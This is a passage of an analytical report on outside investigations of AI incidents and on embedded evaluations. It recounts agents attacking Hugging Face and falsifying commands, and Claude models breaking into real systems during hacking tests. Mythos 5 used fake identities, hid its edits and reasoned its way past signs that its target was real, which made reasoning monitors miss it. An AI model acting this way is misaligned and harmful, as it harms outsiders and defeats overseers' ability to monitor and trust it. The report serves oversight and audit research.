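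The larger collection changed METR's account of the attack. After the second visit, METR still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. It had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually referring to the coordinator that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

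METR also discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. If the problem was equally common in the first 285 transcripts, about 20 of them contained it. METR had already searched all 285 for deception aimed at people without noticing any falsified commands. It discovered the problem by following up some results of a deception search, and then wrote a search specifically for tampering.

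METR therefore missed the falsified commands at least partly because its assessment covered too little. More transcripts made them easier to find, but METR also had to change what it was looking for. Extra days helped because the team could use one day's results to decide what to ask the next, which a two-day visit barely allowed.

METR's openness about the gaps seems to have helped it get more evidence. On 3 August, it proposed that OpenAI supply a much broader set of records, but offered to continue without them if it could describe the limitations clearly. OpenAI chose to continue without the broader set, saying it would take much more time to assemble. METR's second draft then warned that important events might be missing. OpenAI responded by collecting most of the missing transcripts and inviting the team back.

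### AI models as investigators

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The TIME article *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes it as a paradox that investigating more powerful AI may require relying on AI.

Even with a few more weeks, people could not have read all the transcripts themselves. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read, and many of the actual transcripts were several times longer.

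The model made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

METR also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol sympathised with the agents it was investigating. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The model did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy of the model to review the case, the second copy suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

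METR found no specific case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Using another developer's model for the analysis would have avoided asking a model to judge copies of itself, but would not have solved the general problem of unreliable analysis.

The short visits made these problems worse, because METR had little time to check what the model produced. METR ran 12 searches across the full collection, each for a different kind of behaviour. It did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of them, which covered large joint projects, how agents organised their teams, and how they evaded automated security. METR wrote about all three subjects using other evidence, but it may have missed important cases that its own searches had found.

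### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI described the work as an "independent investigation". METR accepted free computing credits but no payment, and its team drew its own conclusions. But OpenAI controlled the evidence and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others.

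OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR admits it was aware that a report that was too damaging might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

In its defence, METR says that it stands by its substantive claims and that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked. It also published a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said so. This gives readers some protection, although they must trust METR's judgement of what was important.

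The published findings support METR's defence. Its report describes at length how 700 agents attacked another company and how agents falsified their own records, which a report written to please OpenAI would be unlikely to dwell on. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz, who had been disappointed by OpenAI's report, wrote that he was astonished by how much more METR had revealed.

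OpenAI's influence probably mattered more in deciding which questions METR could ask. METR could report honestly on 7 to 13 July and still leave readers with a poor understanding of what happened in May or on 19 July. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was out of scope, so nobody outside OpenAI checked its promised improvements in August. In October, METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

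Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the idea that trade secrets make deeper access impossible. She argues that outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, and that those industries also care about intellectual property. The comparison shows that confidentiality problems can be solved. But inspectors in those industries usually have legal powers, while METR has to persuade companies to give it access, and they can refuse next time.

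### What METR wanted instead

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had recorded 44 incidents in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

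METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did, which parts of their training caused it, and whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. The August investigation had only some of the access needed to do this.

| METR's proposal | What METR had in August |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over less than three weeks |
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
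| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Just over 90 per cent of activity on the main board by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |

*METR's proposal for root-cause investigations compared with its August access*

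METR accepted that a narrower investigation could supply basic facts sooner, and the August report gave the public those facts within a month. A full investigation would have taken much longer, but it can still follow a narrow one if the company preserves the evidence and lets investigators return for the harder questions.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had led an attack, but it may hinder further investigation. Most of the agents involved were copies of that model, and investigators would need to run it again to find out whether it would have done something worse under different conditions.

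## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check whether its own hacking tests had stayed inside their sandboxes. On 23 July 2026, it began reviewing 141,006 past runs. By the next day, it had found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

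### A closed network that was open

All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. These challenges measure hacking skill, which helps Anthropic decide what safeguards a model needs. Irregular, one of the private evaluators, supplied them. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

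Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third company's application.

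In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the company's search had missed. One showed another case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed any. Anthropic reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious.

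The January break-in happened before Opus 4.6 was released in February, so Anthropic's files already contained unread evidence of a serious failure while the company and its outside testers were assessing the model. It is unclear whether the released version would have done the same, because the break-in involved an early checkpoint and Anthropic had not yet studied the case in depth.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic restarted that run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

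Mythos 5's behaviour was more worrying. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, it kept attacking until the evidence became unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic also said it should not have relied on the model's own statements about what it believed.

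*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes similar cases at Meta and Google. Meta reported a problem with an outside hacking test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model in August, and Google said in September that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. These cases may not be independent evidence of how often tests reach real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published before Google's disclosure, attributes all the disclosures after Anthropic's to the same fault in one of its test scenarios. A vendor's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once, and an audit of any one developer's model would not reveal it.

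### Three days on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. The institute wanted to test what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have, so it also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute expected agents to download tools from the internet and did not anticipate that they would target real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

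Between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

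On the morning of 28 July, a general security alert flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier and no monitor had been watching the runs themselves.

The institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. One was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and nine were among Mythos 5's 43, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. At Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five, 13 independent runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such action, so even a small test would probably have caught the problem if someone had been checking the agents' conduct.

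However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. These agents needed only a public website to share information, whereas OpenAI's agents had shared a private server.

The test was partly at fault, because in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. This fits METR's finding that agents tend to misbehave when they are stuck. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

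### Replaying the attack

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook them for a simulated person. During a long run, software periodically replaces the model's earlier text with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Each replay continued from a version of this summary, and another program simulated the internet so that no replay could affect anyone.

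The added information did not measurably change the attack rate. Even with all 16 pieces, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate under those conditions is at least 88 per cent. But the information did change what the model said when asked separately. With about four pieces added, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

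An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. Clear rules in the original prompt might therefore have prevented much of the behaviour. Three attacks in 25 replays is still a lot for a model that had just read an order not to, although the order came in a summary and not in the user's instructions.

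Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One circular argument was that a proper exercise would never have the model target a stranger, so this person must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, as it had done before uploading its package to PyPI.

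If the model had simply been confused, some of its mistakes should have gone in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because training had rewarded finishing tasks. They could not test that explanation because they had no access to details of the training. Anthropic had that access but could not identify a single cause.

Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. But the result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between words and actions in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

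### Why newer Claude models attacked less

A replay of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so the institute also built 100 different simulated hacking challenges. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and recorded the main reason models gave when they didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
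|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
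| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

*Results of the UK institute's 100 simulated challenges*

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly judged that an attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might expect an attack to succeed and try it. OpenAI's models attacked more with each release, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5.

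That improvement is hard to interpret because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the lower attack rates.

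Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. When it added more alignment exercises, models showed less biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But that test measured biased reasoning rather than attacks, and the institute noticed that Opus 5.5 generally held back when it suspected an alignment test. Training and test recognition could each explain part of the result. Running more of these simulations would not settle the question, because a model that recognises them would still behave well.

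Suspicion can also bias the results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the computer outputs it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real.

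Anthropic ran its own re-enactment, which put the models in the same order as the institute's tests but produced different rates. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. The institute's figures for those two newer models were 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Anthropic recreated a particular incident, while the institute used a wide range of scenarios and a different definition of harm. These follow-ups are good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to attack outsiders, and that ignorance about its target does not explain this, but they can't show how often any of these models would attack outsiders in real work.

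### Agents on Epoch AI's website

Such incidents continued after the disclosures of July and August. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. They did not access any private data.

Trajectory Labs' test was an alignment evaluation, which looks at how a model behaves and not just how well it can hack. It could therefore have been designed to detect misconduct, unlike the capture-the-flag challenges, but the agents could still reach real systems.

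Agents have also tried to bypass restrictions on real websites while taking ordinary public benchmarks. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by MiniMax, xAI and GLM models to pass registration and anti-bot checks, though Transluce did not establish that any succeeded. These attempts were much less serious than Mythos 5's break-in, but they suggest that any test with live internet access needs limits on what agents may do online.

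### Whether the tests failed or succeeded

These incidents look like strong evidence against bounded assessments. Anthropic's audits before the June release of Mythos 5 had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had found milder forms of the same faults in Anthropic's models, such as reckless searches for passwords, but Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules. Its vendor's faulty tests accidentally created that kind of situation, and, as with ExploitGym, the scoring did not take conduct into account.

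But testing exposed the behaviour. The companies that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because it had kept complete records of its test runs. A customer's agent that did the same thing might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. If that is right, the hacking tests revealed a tendency that customers would rarely have encountered.

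The institute's follow-up also supports bounded testing. Within two months of its incident, it had built a repeatable, fully simulated test from what it learned and used it on GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's two earlier models. The test's designers now knew what to look for, as OpenAI did when it wrote its own test after the Hugging Face attack.

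The institute goes too far, though, when it presents the July incident as an example of a controlled evaluation exposing dangerous behaviour. It did not control what the agent did to outsiders, and a network alert, not the test's results, revealed the problem. Most of the credit belongs to the security staff who investigated the alert and the researchers who then read the transcripts.

On balance, the incidents are good evidence of coverage error but weak evidence that tests are too short. More runs of the same challenges would have caused more break-ins without changing what the scores measured. Duration may still have mattered. The runs in Anthropic's four cases each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while Tern's longest run lasted six hours and might have ended before the agent gave up on the intended target and looked elsewhere.

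Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments, so better containment would have revealed less, as in OpenAI's test. A simulated internet protects outsiders, but GPT-6 Astra usually labeled it as fake. Testing on the real internet gives more realistic evidence but puts outsiders at risk.

### Consent, monitoring and full reporting

Professional security testers get the owner's permission before they attack a system, and agree on which parts they may touch. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived had given no such permission. A vendor's contract with a developer can't supply it, because neither owns the systems that an agent might reach. If testers cannot get consent from everyone whose systems the agent might reach, they have to restrict its access. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer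 controls on network traffic. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Monitoring would have shortened the delays, which ranged from about three days at the institute to about seven months for Anthropic's January case. Monitors that read models' reasoning worked on OpenAI's agents, but when Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that watched for dangerous actions and blocked them as they happened caught such behaviour reliably. A test therefore needs a monitor that checks what an agent does and which systems it contacts, regardless of what the agent writes about them.

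Full reporting means publishing the number of runs as well as the worst transcript. The institute disclosed that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, so readers can tell the problem was frequent. Testers also need to search old records, since neither Anthropic nor the institute had been looking for this behaviour. The Record reported that the institute has started checking about 40,000 past test samples.

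A developer's first explanation may need correcting, as Anthropic's change of mind between July and September suggests, and outside review can help do that. METR is investigating all four of Anthropic's cases under an eight-week agreement that can be extended, compared with its six days on site at OpenAI. It can also read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information.

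## Assessors who work inside the company

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research proposes embedded assessments, in which outsiders work on an AI developer's premises with the same access as employees. METR began its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, whereas Apollo wants outsiders in place before that happens. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model about to be released. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught failures like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

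### The argument about final checkpoints

Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or corrupt its successor's training long before release. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Claude Mythos 5's attacks in the same summer fit this argument less well. The model overstepped so often that even a small test of the finished version could have exposed the behaviour if the test had checked the model's conduct. Testers needed that kind of test more than they needed access to an earlier checkpoint.

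Release testing gave a partial warning about OpenAI's models. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents, and found record levels of cheating. It published this finding 12 days before the agents regained internet access in July. A careful reader could have expected Sol to cheat on a benchmark full of unsolved tasks, though probably not to join hundreds of other agents in attacking a company.

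Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and the attack on Hugging Face strongly supports this. Someone who could only send prompts to a model would not have known that OpenAI ran its hacking tests without misconduct monitoring, or that the sandboxes all shared a server. Employees could have known, and some saw warning signs without stopping the tests. An assessor with an employee's access might have learned no more than they did. To prevent the attack, the assessor would also have had to either persuade OpenAI to stop the tests or alert someone outside the company. An outsider with no product to launch might have pressed harder than OpenAI's staff did.

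Apollo Research (2026) also cites evaluation awareness as a reason to give assessors deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. This may become the best reason for embedding assessors, but it explains little of what went wrong in the summer. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their plans, and Mythos 5 rarely suspected that anyone was testing its conduct. Deeper access might not solve the problem either, since the best tools in AuditBench used only a model's inputs and outputs. However, assessors inside a company can study records of a model's ordinary work, which the model has less reason to mistake for a test.

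Apollo therefore makes a good case for testing earlier and for examining the company as well as the model. Its argument that only employee-level access is enough is less convincing, because METR had identified the main motive behind the attack in its spring assessment without that access. Apollo also has an interest in this conclusion, as it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

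### What the companies promised in September

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access for independent embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made the same promise on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. It also warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

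Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewarded deception or getting around restrictions. OpenAI also wants them to test how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls under realistic conditions.

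These questions would have been useful before July, when OpenAI had rewarded some misconduct in training and was relying on a sandbox that agents had already escaped. The principles also give a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them and let it request redactions.

Anthropic has since opened some of its work to METR. Besides investigating the company's hacking incidents, METR published a report in November on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Outsiders have therefore obtained important information from Anthropic, but each project covers a particular subject, and neither shows that Anthropic has delivered the general employee-level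 access it pledged.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
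| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal activity |

*OpenAI's first embedded assessments*

Apollo planned to send six people for four months. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

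1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect any reasoning behind it.

These claims cover much more than an ordinary test of a finished model does, and the third would be very hard to establish. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of its internal agent traffic when METR examined it in October, and even with perfect access to the monitoring records, Apollo would learn nothing about the rest. Apollo could therefore find an attempt at subversion in the records but couldn't use them to show that none had occurred.

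METR's pilot covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This gives METR more freedom than it had in August, but under these terms it still can't follow a problem into a different run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

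Transluce's six weeks began in early December. Its staff will study how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). This is a direct way to look for coverage error. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will see only selected tests, so they may struggle to judge what the full set leaves out. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

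Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much basis for judging them.

### How the terms compare with an employee's access

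Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Conversations with staff are also restricted. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out an assessor's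 blind spots.

The approved list could keep assessors from speaking to the people they most need to hear from. If one of the two employees who complained about unmonitored hacking tests had not been on it, that employee could still have approached Apollo, but only by letting OpenAI know about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Staff may have become more reluctant to talk since September. OpenAI fired three safety researchers over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three deny mishandling sensitive information and say that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*,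 says they were involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says it dismissed them for a "significant breach of trust" and not for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but a formal right to interview employees is less useful if they fear for their jobs.

Apollo also can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence for it. This protects readers from office rumour, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may exist only in employees' memories. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

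OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions weaken their reports. These terms are better than the ones METR had for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve.

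The most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement is that its staff can't publish results about internal-only models, though they will have access to at least one. If they had worked under the same terms in July, they could not have published results about the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. They could have reported their findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's report. A committee with the authority to stop a test might do more good than a public report months later, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

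OpenAI defends itself by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is compatible with the critics' complaint, because assessors can have deep access to a few tools and models and no access to the rest.

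### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision during negotiations. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing.

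Chen's use of the word "initial" means both men could be partly right. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so it may have planned to start with a narrow part of training and widen the access later. But OpenAI had promised in its announcement that even the first stage would include access to selected public and unreleased models, test results and monitoring records. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less. Chen did not specify in his published reply what access OpenAI had intended to give.

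Nightingale argued in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, that the announcement already fell short of Altman's promise, and that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. Apollo had never regarded the pilot as a complete embedded assessment. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible one. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), refers to "scoped rules of access".

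Scope limits this assessment more than time does. Six people working for four months would have about 520 working days, compared with 60 for Tern's team. If the scope is read narrowly, Apollo could spend all of them on one part of one model's training. It might learn whether that part rewarded subversion, and perhaps whether monitors would have noticed the reasoning, but it could learn almost nothing about what the model did during internal use and nothing about other models. Doubling the team or staying until summer would give a more precise answer to the same narrow question.

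The public argument is useful because readers of Apollo's eventual reports will know to check what Apollo could examine. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right makes it harder to pass off a narrow assessment as a broad one, though it doesn't give Apollo access to anything.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with more time, access and authority than the last.

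| Level | Length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions of a system, including written reasoning; some non-public information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal documents, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems in anything the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
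| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, internal safety communications, authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Level 3 access plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

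*Proposed levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain.*

At the first level, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Tern did not quite reach this level, because it tested one version for ten days and could not read the agent's reasoning.

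Auditors at the second level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the written rules. They can catch negligence and selective reporting, but they assume that the company is not trying to deceive them and that the areas they sample are typical.

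At the third level, everything the company does is in scope unless someone makes an exception. Auditors watch training runs and major decisions as they happen, and a certificate is no longer valid when something important changes. At the fourth level, auditors assume that the company may be actively cheating, so they would use tamper-evident records and inspect computing hardware to look for hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses for this level such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

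The proposal, published in January 2026, described the first level as achievable at that time, the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. It recommended the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An audit at the second level might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The lack of monitoring on the hacking tests didn't depend on anyone at OpenAI deceiving anyone, so auditors could have found it through interviews and incident records if their sample had included those tests. Auditors at the third level would have depended less on luck because they would have been watching continuously. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper's lists of what each level can detect are judgements rather than measurements, and nobody has compared audits at different levels on the same company.

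OpenAI's pilots don't fit any one level. Apollo's four months match the second level, but if its scope covers only part of one model's training, it will know less about the company than a second-level auditor should. Transluce has only six weeks, but it can see some second-level material, such as safety-case documents and training transcripts. The Slack messages that Von Arx wants assessors to read resemble the internal safety communications that third-level auditors would see. A long audit may therefore give less assurance than its length suggests, so its scope and access need to be checked separately.

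Brundage and colleagues also suggest repeating different checks at different intervals. A company's safety culture changes slowly, so they suggest reviewing it in depth once or twice a year. A new training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes quickly, such as a model's settings. Under this schedule, the start of training for OpenAI's research model in June could have prompted a new review.

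### A legal duty from 2028

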